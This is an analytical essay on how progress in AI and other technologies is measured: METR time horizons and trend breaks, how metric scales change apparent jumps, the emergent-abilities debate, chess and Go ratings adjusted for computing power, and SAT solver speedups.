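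After the correction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon in METR's March analysis, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. This estimate is very sensitive to seemingly minor choices. When METR left out the small share of its tasks that it had published, the horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent. The drop came almost entirely from a few public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. METR suspected that the high scores were genuine and that the drop reflected how much a few tasks can matter. The difference between the two horizons equals 65 days of progress on a trend that doubles every 89 days, and 145 days on one that doubles every 197 days.

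Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which made its success curve flatter. A flatter curve gives a strong model a longer 50 percent horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed data showed better performance.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take at least eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. It found that 80 percent of such estimates fell within a factor of four of the true time. Because the longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates, these errors probably inflate the horizons of the best models. METR roughly estimated that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

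These problems affect new records more than old ones. A new record usually belongs to the model closest to the limit of what the tasks can measure, where METR has the least data. The value being tested for a jump is therefore often the least certain one in the series.

Since May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An increase from 12 to 16 hours is only 0.42 of a doubling, which would take 37 days on the faster trend and 82 days on the slower one. A model released a few months after Opus 4.6 could therefore be exactly on trend and still be outside the range that METR can measure well.

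### Testing METR's trend for a break

METR's first report, in early 2025, already mentioned that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate used only six data points. Later models made the faster trend more credible, but it is hard to determine when it began.

In an informal reanalysis of the record-setting models, a blogger removed a random fifth of the results, compared a single line with a broken one by BIC, and repeated this a few thousand times. The blogger concluded that the broken line fit better. The middle half of the estimated break dates lay between late February and early May 2024. One date in twenty fell at or before the start of 2023, and hardly any fell after mid-May 2024. Removing results at random shows whether the break depends on one or two models, but it cannot detect an error that all the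 results share, such as a systematic bias in the lengths of the longest tasks.

Epoch AI placed the break in METR's series in October 2024 and estimated that progress became 40 percent faster. The two break dates are about half a year apart, so the choice between them determines whether a model released in the summer of 2024 counts as part of the old trend or the new one.

Epoch AI's later report on acceleration used a test better suited to measuring jumps. Epoch AI fitted each of eight curves to the early part of a series, used the fit to predict later results, then added one more result and repeated. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months. Unlike METR's published doubling times, these fits exclude the results they predict. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in METR's series, but several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so it could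 not give an exact rate.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar conclusion with a different statistical model, which lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A steady exponential fit to METR's newer data gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95 percent range of 3.7 to 5.1. Two curves that allow growth to speed up and one that levels off fit the data equally well. With the older models included, the data have a visible kink that none of these smooth curves follows closely.

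The curves give similar values for past records but different forecasts. Steady exponential growth gives an average forecast of September 2028 for a one-month horizon, while a steadily accelerating curve gives November 2027. A model that reached this horizon in November 2027 would be ten months ahead of the exponential trend but exactly on the accelerating one.

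## How the measurement scale changes the size of a jump

AlexNet was about three, four or six years early, depending on how its error rate is expressed. The choice of scale changes the distances between records, and therefore the size of a jump. It doesn't change which results are records, because accuracy, odds and the logarithm of the error rate all rank programs in the same order. A longer record would have given a more reliable estimate of the earlier rate of progress, but researchers would still have had to choose a scale.

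### One series on four scales

Suppose the record on a benchmark rises by ten points a year, from 50 to 90 percent correct, and a new program then reaches 98 percent. The table shows these six results on four scales. The last row applies AI Impacts' linear formula to each column, using years 0 to 4 for the earlier rate.

| Year | Accuracy | −ln(error rate) | Odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
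| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.92 | 1.5 | 70 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.20 | 2.3 | 147 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.61 | 4 | 241 |
| 4 | 90% | 2.30 | 9 | 382 |
| 5 | 98% | 3.91 | 49 | 676 |
| Timing of the last record | 0.2 years late | 3.0 years early | 19 years early | 2.1 years early |

Measured by accuracy, the last gain was eight points, slightly less than usual. On the logarithmic scale it was large, because the error rate fell to a fifth of its starting value over four years and then to a fifth of that in one year. The odds, or the number of right answers per wrong one, rose by 8 in the first four years and by 40 in the fifth, so on this scale the record passes the ten-year threshold. The reciprocal of the error rate, one of the scales that AI Impacts used for AlexNet, always gives the same number of years as the odds because it is always exactly one more than the odds.

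The last column converts the odds of a correct answer into an Elo lead, 400 × log₁₀(odds), as if each question were an opponent. Near a perfect score, this behaves much like the logarithm of the error rate, and each tenfold cut in errors adds about 400 points. The two scales differ greatly on a hard benchmark where scores are still low. A rise from 1 to 10 percent correct adds 417 Elo points but reduces errors by only one eleventh.

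A researcher who measures odds and assumes exponential growth also gets 2.1 years, because a straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in odds. Picking a scale for a straight-line fit therefore also determines the shape of the trend.

### Constantin's correction

In a January 2017 survey of AI benchmarks, Sarah Constantin wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, since accuracy on ImageNet had begun to flatten. She later added a correction noting that accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink near the top no matter how well researchers are doing. She found roughly linear improvement from 2010 to 2016 when measuring performance by the negative logarithm of the error rate, with a discontinuity in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

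On the logarithmic scale, AlexNet's jump remains, but the slowdown after it disappears. The 2013 winner's gain was three quarters of AlexNet's, compared with half in raw accuracy, so progress after the jump looks much faster.

Constantin plotted six image benchmarks in the same way the following month. All of them rose over time, except possibly MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and some were clearly linear. By the figures in her first survey, the best MNIST error rate fell from 0.7 or 0.8 percent in 1998 to 0.4 percent within five years, but took up to fifteen more years to reach 0.21 percent. Even on the logarithmic scale, which corrects for the ceiling on accuracy, the later progress was only about a third as fast.

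### Tasks that allow no mistakes

Some tests give credit only when every part of an answer is right. If a task has ten steps and a program gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 80 to 90 to 95 percent therefore raises the score from about 11 to 35 to 60 percent. Increasing p by one percentage point adds about 1.4 points to the score when p starts at 80 percent and about 6.6 points when it starts at 95 percent.

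Scoring only whole tasks can make steady progress look like a discontinuity. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be correct, and the error rate per step halves every year, from 80 percent to 40 and then to 20. The score on the whole task rises from one in ten million to 0.6 percent and then to 10.7 percent. Judged against a straight line through the first two scores, the third came almost 16 years early, even though the error rate kept halving on schedule and no new method caused the jump.

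Under the exponential formula, the same result is nine months late, because the score had grown about 59,000-fold the year before. In practice, a test with a few hundred questions would almost certainly show the first score as zero, so no growth rate could be calculated.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a formula for the length of task a model can finish half the time. If the model's success rate per step is p, that length is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps, which is about 7 steps at 90 percent, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. If long tasks in METR's collection behave like chains of steps, time horizons can keep doubling while the gains per step get smaller. However, the formula assumes that success per step stays constant, and the paper's experiments found that it does not. The formula also assumes that models don't correct their mistakes, which they may do.

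### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The same arithmetic is behind a dispute about emergent abilities, which are jumps over model size and not over time.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects examples of such abilities, many from BIG-bench, a set of more than 200 tests for language models. On arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

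The BIG-bench team had its own measure of breakthroughs:

breakthrough score = (highest result − lowest result) ÷ √(median squared step from one model size to the next)

The score is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst one. Three equal steps give a score of 3. Results of 25, 26, 25, 26 and 60 percent give a score of 35, because the 35-point range is divided by a typical step of only one point, which may be noise. A nearly flat start makes the score very large, as it does when jumps are measured in years of progress.

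Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They applied the breakthrough score to BIG-bench and found possible emergence under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. The 92 percent is weaker evidence that these metrics caused the jumps if most of the tests used them anyway.

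"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones, then scored the same outputs in two ways. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of symbols that had to be changed, added or deleted to correct each answer fell smoothly. Testing with more questions showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero. The original tests had too few questions to catch their rare correct answers. The paper also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks just by adding a cutoff to the scoring.

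Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models already assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They still thought harsh scoring was an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that grading only the model's most probable option also imposes a threshold. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the jumps they examined disappeared.

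Some jumps remain even with a smoother metric. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei pointed to a task of transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where even the smooth measure has a large kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed on two collections of exam questions over the course of training. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level.

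Chance can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting values. On an addition task, their scores formed separate clusters, even on a continuous metric, instead of spreading evenly between success and failure. Larger models succeed more often, so a jump between two sizes may partly reflect a lucky run at the larger one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned which parts of a text to connect for the task. It isn't clear how much these small-model results apply to the largest models.

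The choice of metric therefore explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Even with a smooth metric, it can be hard to predict when the score people care about will rise. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options, as well as on how much it gives to the right one. Researchers have made some progress on other kinds of tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a very fine-grained evaluation that lets researchers use small models to predict how likely a larger one is to solve a particular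 problem.

### Seventeen jumps or none

The two Royal Navy series show most plainly that the number of jumps can depend on the curve used to model past growth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* assumes growth was linear at first and exponential later, and lists 17 jumps of ten years or more in these series, two fewer than Grace's summary. None of these jumps remain when the series are measured against a hyperbola.

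For tonnage, the hyperbola is

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. AI Impacts considered it because 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls in a fairly straight line. The largest jump in the exponential version belongs to *Warrior*, an iron-hulled warship of 1860, which was 77 years early in tonnage. On the hyperbola it was nine years early.

However, the comparison unfairly favors the hyperbola, which reaches infinity in about 1869. The curve implies that a ship of any size should exist by then, so no ship can be ahead of it by more than the years remaining. The *Great Eastern*'s 11 years was the maximum possible in 1858. Seven of the 17 jumps date from 1859 or later, when a ten-year jump was practically impossible on this curve. The other ten are better evidence for the hyperbola, because they could have been jumps on it but were not.

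In a brief look for causes, AI Impacts found that *Ville de Paris*, *Hibernia* and *Queen*, which account for five of the 17 jumps, did not seem to use dramatically different technology from earlier ships. This is consistent with the exponential curve being wrong and the ships being part of an accelerating trend. *Warrior*, however, had an iron hull, which plausibly allowed an immediate increase in size because wooden ships were close to their practical limit. Fitting a hyperbola removes all 17 jumps, so it may discard a real effect of the new material along with several false alarms.

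### Choosing a scale

A trend that fits the records closely doesn't show that the scale is right, because a researcher can rescale any rising series of records to make progress look perfectly steady. A different scale can make almost any record look like a leap, so a researcher who chooses the scale after seeing the results can make progress look either steady or sudden.

One remedy is to choose the scale beforehand. AI Impacts nearly does this by preferring linear or exponential trends. The rule probably produced some false discontinuities in the ship data, but it limits how far a researcher can adjust the count. The danger is greater in large collections of tests. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues report about 40 metrics per task and ten model families. That makes almost 90,000 combinations, some of which will look abrupt by chance.

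Constantin changed scales after seeing the data, but she could have given her reason, that accuracy has a ceiling on every benchmark, before the first ImageNet contest. It seems fair to test any later change of scale by whether the reason for it could have been given before seeing the data.

The other remedy is to use the scale that matches what people want from the system. Wei defended exact scoring this way, arguing that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that 37 isn't much use even though it is close. A common metric also may not reflect improvements that users notice. Constantin reported that in 2016 people rated Google's new neural translations 60 to 87 percent better than the old ones, but that it was unclear whether neural networks had improved BLEU, a score based on word overlap with a reference translation.

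Different users may need different scales, though. One customer of the invented program that went from 90 to 98 percent might pay someone to check every answer and fix the wrong ones. For that customer the new version is a little late, because it saves eight corrections per hundred answers, compared with ten in each earlier year. Another customer might want to leave the program running until it makes a mistake. The average run goes from 10 answers to 50, which makes the new version 19 years early for that customer.

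## Chess and Go ratings, raw and adjusted for computing power

Chess and Go records help separate the effect of new methods from that of faster computers, because they cover both the programs' strength and the computers they ran on. In chess, researchers can also test each effect separately by running an old program on a new computer or a new program on an old one.

### The Swedish chess ratings

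The Swedish Chess Computer Association had programs play thousands of games against one another at tournament speed and calculated Elo ratings from the results. The leader in 1984 was a chess computer with a 4-megahertz processor. From 2001 to 2007 every leading program ran on the same type of 1,200-megahertz PC, and in 2008 the association introduced a PC with four processor cores. The hardware was standard for a few years at a time but became much faster over the whole period.

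The best rating rose from 1,631 at the end of 1984 to 2,935 at the end of 2007, or about 57 points a year. A year later it was 3,238. That gain of 303 points equals 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the record came 4.3 years early. AI Impacts found this four-year jump but no jump of ten years or more in the series.

No year-end leader on the list beat the 2008 rating until 2013, and then by only three points. By that time the best rating was slightly below the list's pre-2008 trend. The jump had delivered about five years of progress early without changing the slope of the trend.

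Constantin's survey linked the jump to new hardware, but Grace had found that a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time as the hardware changed. The association moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Two other rating lists, whose hardware did not change, also showed large jumps when Rybka 3 appeared, but these were roughly 120 points smaller than the Swedish one. The new computer therefore explains about 40 percent of the Swedish jump, which leaves 183 points for the program.

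The trend of 57 points a year includes the effect of earlier hardware upgrades, while the 183-point jump excludes the effect of hardware. Dividing 183 by 57 therefore doesn't show that Deep Rybka 3 was only 2.2 years early.

The list gives a rough estimate of progress from software alone. Between the end of 1995 and the end of 2007, the year's leader ran on a faster type of machine than the previous leader only in 1997, 1999 and 2001. The record rose by 317 points in those three years and by 312 in the other nine, or about 35 points a year when the machine stayed the same. At that rate, 183 points equal 5.3 years of progress, and Deep Rybka 3 was again 4.3 years early.

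The exact match is partly luck. The 120 points are an average, for example, and a program that makes good use of four cores would have gained more. Adjusting for hardware shrinks a jump relative to the earlier trend only if hardware contributed a larger share of the jump than of the trend. Here the share was about two fifths in both.

### Chess records missing from the list

Because the association tested programs on ordinary machines, its list leaves out Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's 480 specialized processors could examine 200 million positions a second (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). The best program on the Swedish list in 1997 was rated 2,418, and the list did not reach 2,800 until 2004. If Deep Blue played at about 2,800, it was about seven years ahead of the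 list, a larger jump than the one in 2008. A complete raw series would also include earlier special machines such as Deep Thought, and Deep Blue's lead over those was smaller.

AlphaZero, the chess program that Google DeepMind presented in 2017, is also missing from the Swedish list. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts its rating just below 3,500. The Swedish record was 3,366 at the end of 2016, so AlphaZero was about a year and a half early if the two ratings are comparable. By the end of 2018, the Swedish record had reached 3,502.

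The last decade of the series has another limitation, because chess ratings may have a ceiling. A post by Princeton CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, describes a hypothetical player who makes one imperfect move every two games. This player matches a perfect opponent in the half of its games without an error, so it scores at least 25 percent overall and is rated no more than about 200 points lower. The post uses Ken Regan's research on the error rates of the best programs to estimate that perfect play would earn a rating of about 3,600.

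Grace knew of no particular upper bound, but the Swedish ratings have since flattened, gaining only 13 points between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, when the association discontinued the list. A ten-year jump after 2008 would have required a gain of about 600 points in one year. A ceiling near 3,600 would have ruled that out, as with raw error on ImageNet.

### AlphaGo's rating on different machines

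Go is harder for computers than chess because each turn offers many more moves. After each player has moved once, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a game of Go in about 130,000. The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program simulates many quick games from the current position to the end and concentrates on the moves that tend to win.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo kept this search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network proposes moves, and a value network estimates who will win. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in a formal match.

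In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) also rated AlphaGo in a tournament with earlier programs, using an Elo scale on which Fan Hui has 2,908 points. The table lists ordinary processors separately from graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once and suit neural networks well.

| Program | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Elo rating |
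|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 1 | 0 | 431 |
| Fuego | 16 | 0 | 1,148 |
| Pachi | 16 | 0 | 1,298 |
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, several machines | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| AlphaGo, several machines | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
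| AlphaGo, several machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, several machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The comparison is approximate. DeepMind gave AlphaGo two seconds per move when it varied the hardware, while Crazy Stone and Zen had five seconds.

### Brundage's argument

The largest version of AlphaGo had 60 times as many ordinary processors as Crazy Stone, plus 280 graphics processors. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before AlphaGo's March 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that this extra hardware made the advance in method look larger than it was. He suggested keeping separate records for programs with little computing power and a small team and for programs with a lot of computing power and a large team. Comparing Crazy Stone with the largest AlphaGo mixes the two categories.

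He relied mainly on the version with a single graphics processor, which he wrote was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest experimental version of Zen. Its lead over Crazy Stone in the table is 252 points, enough to win about 81 percent of games.

Brundage also wanted to adjust for data and staff. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. Its team had 15 to 20 people, while one or two people at Facebook had built a competing program, darkforest. Neural networks were already speeding up progress in other Go programs. The best version of darkforest had gained two or three amateur ranks within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached a higher rank than the standard one.

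DeepMind said people had thought a win over a professional Go player was at least a decade away. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey behind such claims. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was one year off. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early judged by reported performance, but that it was unclear whether it was early at all compared with a trend that allowed for the extra hardware, data and effort.

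### How strong AlphaGo was on one machine

The version of AlphaGo with one graphics processor is an unusually weak point of comparison. Adding a second raised its rating by 557 points, more than all later hardware increases combined. One graphics processor probably could not evaluate positions fast enough for the 40 search processes. With two, AlphaGo was 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone.

The large computer cluster also contributed less than its size suggests. The largest version of AlphaGo was rated 1,239 points above Crazy Stone, but a version running on one machine with eight graphics processors already led Crazy Stone by 961. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When Silver and colleagues gave its opponents four free moves at the start, it still won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone and 86 percent against Zen.

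Without any search, AlphaGo's policy network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, which simulated 100,000 games before every move. When DeepMind kept the search but removed both networks, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 1,457. This stripped-down program had less built-in knowledge of Go than the best earlier programs, so its low rating overstates AlphaGo's advance over them. Still, the result shows that 48 processors and the old kind of search were not enough to produce a large jump.

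DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero without data from human games. Thompson and colleagues list its rating as 5,135, compared with 3,800 for the human champion Shin Jinseo. Superhuman play therefore did not require human examples, though they may have helped AlphaGo in 2015. Staff size is the hardest factor to adjust for, because nobody has measured how many rating points an additional researcher adds.

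Brundage was right that part of the raw jump came from hardware. Most of the jump remains when the program runs on one machine instead of the large cluster, but even that machine had more computing power than the one Crazy Stone ran on.

### Converting the remaining gain into years

To remove the effect of computing power from a rating, a researcher needs to know how many points a program gains when its computing power doubles. Published figures for chess and Go are mostly between 50 and 100 points.

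| Game | Basis of the estimate | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs rated 1,400 to 2,000 in the 1970s | 77 |
| Chess | The Deep Blue team's rule for planning its hardware | 60 |
| Chess | Hardware upgrades on the Swedish list, 1995–2007 | 57 |
| Chess | Comparison of programs since 1957 by Thompson and colleagues | 73 |
| Go | Experiments with MoGo and other programs, collected by Grace | About 100 |
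| Go | AlphaGo with 8 to 280 graphics processors | 54 |
| Go | Comparison of programs since 1990 by Thompson and colleagues | 74 |

The first row comes from matches between versions of the chess program Belle that differed only in speed. Searching one move deeper required about six times the speed and added about 200 points. The gain from each extra move was smaller above 2,000 points. The Swedish figure is a rough calculation from the upgrades of 1997, 1999 and 2001, which raised processor speed from 90 to 1,200 megahertz, or 3.7 doublings. In those three years, ratings rose 213 points more than they would have from software progress of 35 points a year.

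These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Testing one program at different speeds isolates the effect of computing power, while comparing programs from different years also includes improvements in method made over the same period. The rating gain per doubling of computing power usually shrinks as a program gets stronger, so the best estimate comes from programs close in strength to the record being assessed.

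With p points per doubling, the adjustment is

points from computing = p × log₂(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

adjusted jump in years = (gain − points from computing) ÷ (earlier yearly gain − yearly points from computing) − years elapsed since the last record

The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind describes using against Fan Hui, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, is rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. Grace found that Go programs on KGS, a server where people and programs play online, gained about one amateur rank a year between 2007 and 2012. Silver and colleagues equate one rank with roughly 230 points, so AlphaGo's raw gain equals 5.3 years of progress at that rate. This calculation subtracts nothing for elapsed time because the version of Crazy Stone in the tournament was also from 2015.

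Thompson and colleagues also found that the computing power used for Go grew by 95 percent a year. If each doubling of computing power adds 74 points, that growth accounts for about 71 of the 230 points gained per year and leaves 159 for everything else.

A further assumption is needed about how many ordinary processors one graphics processor is worth. The table tries three values.

| One graphics processor counts as | Increase in computing power | Points from computing | Points remaining | Adjusted jump in years |
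|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary processor | 43 times | 402 | 809 | 5.1 |
| 10 ordinary processors | 93 times | 484 | 727 | 4.6 |
| 100 ordinary processors | 588 times | 681 | 530 | 3.3 |

On these assumptions, AlphaGo was three to five years early, which fits Brundage's "a few years ahead of schedule". The estimate would fall by one year for each year that Crazy Stone's level had already been the record.

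The size of the jump depends more on the earlier trend than on the value of a graphics processor. Brundage noted that progress on the KGS server had slowed in the years before AlphaGo. If programs were gaining only half a rank a year, the raw jump would be 10.5 years. The adjusted jump in the middle row would be more than 16 years, because computing power would then explain most of the slow trend but still only 40 percent of AlphaGo's gain.

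Thompson and colleagues report an average gain in Go of 84 points a year since the 1970s. Subtracting 71 points for computing leaves 13, which would make AlphaGo more than fifty years early. This extreme estimate is not credible because it combines different periods and rating scales. Subtracting the effect of computing can also bring the earlier yearly gain close to zero, where a small error matters greatly, as the AlexNet estimates showed.

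### The share of progress that computing explains

Thompson and colleagues compared performance with computing power in five fields. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in performance accounted for by variation in computing power.

| Field | Effect of ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 31 programs | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
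| Go, 104 results | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts, three to seven days ahead | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding, five systems | 6.7 more points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | Drilling success 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

The oil figure describes what was left after the researchers removed a trend over time to account for easy wells running out. The protein figure is based on only five systems because few teams had reported how much computing they used.

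A high share in the last column does not mean that faster computers caused that share of the progress, because computing power and programming methods improved together over the decades and either one alone would track performance closely. In chess, computing power grew by 38 percent a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that gives about 34 points a year, out of an average total gain of 37.6. Better programs would then account for less than four points a year, yet the Swedish record rose by about 35 points a year while the machines stayed the same. The data and periods differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the comparison counts much of the progress in software as progress from computing power.

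Besides the correlation, Thompson and colleagues cited experiments in these fields as evidence that more computing power improves results, such as letting a weather model run longer than its normal time limit to see whether the forecast improves. They also argued that organizations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger machines without good evidence that the machines helped. Both arguments support an effect of computing power but do little to establish how much of the improvement it explains. In their conclusion, they credited the gains to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

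### Old and new chess programs on equal hardware

A more direct test is to run programs from different years on the same machine. Rybka 1.1 was the best chess program in 2006. Grace found it about 200 points weaker than the later Rybka 4.1 on equal hardware. By 2013, the best program using the same number of processors was 256 points stronger than Rybka 1.1. That is an average gain of about 37 points a year, but nearly all of it came in one jump.

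Thompson and colleagues report a test by an analyst named Hippke that covered a longer period. He found that a modern program on a 100-megahertz PC from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power. Better software could therefore have replaced a great deal of hardware in the 1990s. Old programs also become much stronger on modern machines, so better hardware could have made up for some of their weaknesses.

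*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes matches between old and new programs at several levels of computing power, to find how much extra computing an old program needs to play evenly with a new one. Because two programs may have particular strengths against each other, it also recommends checking the results against a third. Modern chess programs can also complicate the comparison because they can contain opening moves, endgame tables and learned rules produced on large computers. Running such a program on an old PC slows its search but preserves the benefits of that earlier computing.

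The same problem affects AlphaGo. Using 50 graphics processors, DeepMind trained the first policy network for about three weeks, improved it through games against itself for a day, and trained the value network for a week. An adjustment based on the hardware used during a match excludes all this training, even when AlphaGo plays on one machine.

### Methods that need large computers

All these adjustments assume that a gain consists of a part from the method and a part from the hardware. But a method may improve results only with enough computing power, and then the size of each part depends on which change comes first.

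AlphaGo illustrates this with real ratings. Crazy Stone has 1,929 points and makes no use of graphics processors, so adding eight of them would not improve it. AlphaGo has 2,181 points with one graphics processor and 2,890 with eight. Ignoring the small difference in ordinary processors, there are two ways to divide the 961 points between Crazy Stone and the stronger AlphaGo:

- If the method changes first, it adds 252 points on a machine with one graphics processor, and seven more processors then add 709. The method gets 26 percent of the credit.
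- If the hardware changes first, it adds nothing to Crazy Stone, and the new method then adds all 961 points. The method gets 100 percent.

Both calculations are correct. A researcher could average them and credit the method with 63 percent of the gain, but averaging is only a convention for dividing a gain that required both changes.

AlphaGo also used its computing power differently from Deep Blue. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the version that beat Lee Sedol had roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Yet AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it used far more computation on each one. Extra hardware helped AlphaGo because its networks could use it to produce better evaluations.

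Brundage also thought that the same algorithms could not have produced a superhuman Go program ten or twenty years earlier, and that the project may have become worth attempting only when computers were fast enough. He suggested that if someone had first tried the method ten or twenty years later, the program might have jumped straight from amateur to superhuman strength because of faster hardware.

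## Algorithmic progress in SAT solving, factoring and physics simulation

Researchers can measure the performance of a program that solves logic problems by timing it, whereas chess ratings depend on the pool of opponents. They can run old and new programs on the same machine, as they did in chess, or, for some methods, count the operations on paper. Either comparison separates gains in method from gains in hardware.

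In principle, three of the fields in Grace's 2013 study suit this approach. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check circuits and software. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, which is easy for 91 but extremely slow for a number with hundreds of digits. Physics simulations calculate the behavior of a system such as the hot gas in a fusion reactor.

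Across her six fields, Grace found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Measured as growth rates, better algorithms would account for a third to a half of all progress. She also found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the estimate "with low confidence" and notes that nobody has updated it since 2013.

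Even comparing algorithms on the same machine may overstate software's contribution to progress. The blog post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that researchers always have decent ideas for better algorithms but need faster computers to explore them. If so, some software gains would have come later without faster hardware.

### Solver speeds from 2007 to 2011

Grace's best data come from the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. The organizers used the same type of machine in the first two and a newer one in 2011. They reused some problems, which gave her 189 comparisons between one competition and the next. For each, she divided the best later time by the best earlier time, then averaged the ratios, weighting every problem equally. The organizers also generated new random problems each year, so for those she compared the times at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

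| Type of problem | Yearly cut in solving time, 2007–2009 | Yearly cut in solving time, 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted | 13% | 36% |
| Random, 25th percentile | 6% | 31% |
| Random, 75th percentile | 23% | 45% |

Progress was much faster in the second period. On the industrial and handcrafted problems, the average ratio was 0.75 in the first period and 0.41 in the second. Under AI Impacts' formula for exponential growth, this is a jump of 4.2 years. However, the second period had a larger share of slow problems, which tended to improve more. The jump is 4.7 years among problems that initially took over 100 seconds and 1.5 years among those that took between 1 and 100 seconds, but the latter figure is based on 12 second-period problems.

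Grace doubted that the newer machine explained the whole difference, but three competitions are too few to show whether 2011 brought a jump or a change of slope. The measure also understates progress because it gives extra weight to problems that someone happened to solve unusually fast the first time. The summary of her study puts solver progress at 5 to 15 percent a year, lower than most of the rates in the study's tables.

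Changes in solving time varied widely around the averages. The ratios of new to old solving times were spread almost evenly between zero and one, so in two years roughly one problem in ten became at least ten times faster to solve. About 6 percent of the times changed by less than 1 percent, and a few problems took two to ten times longer than before.

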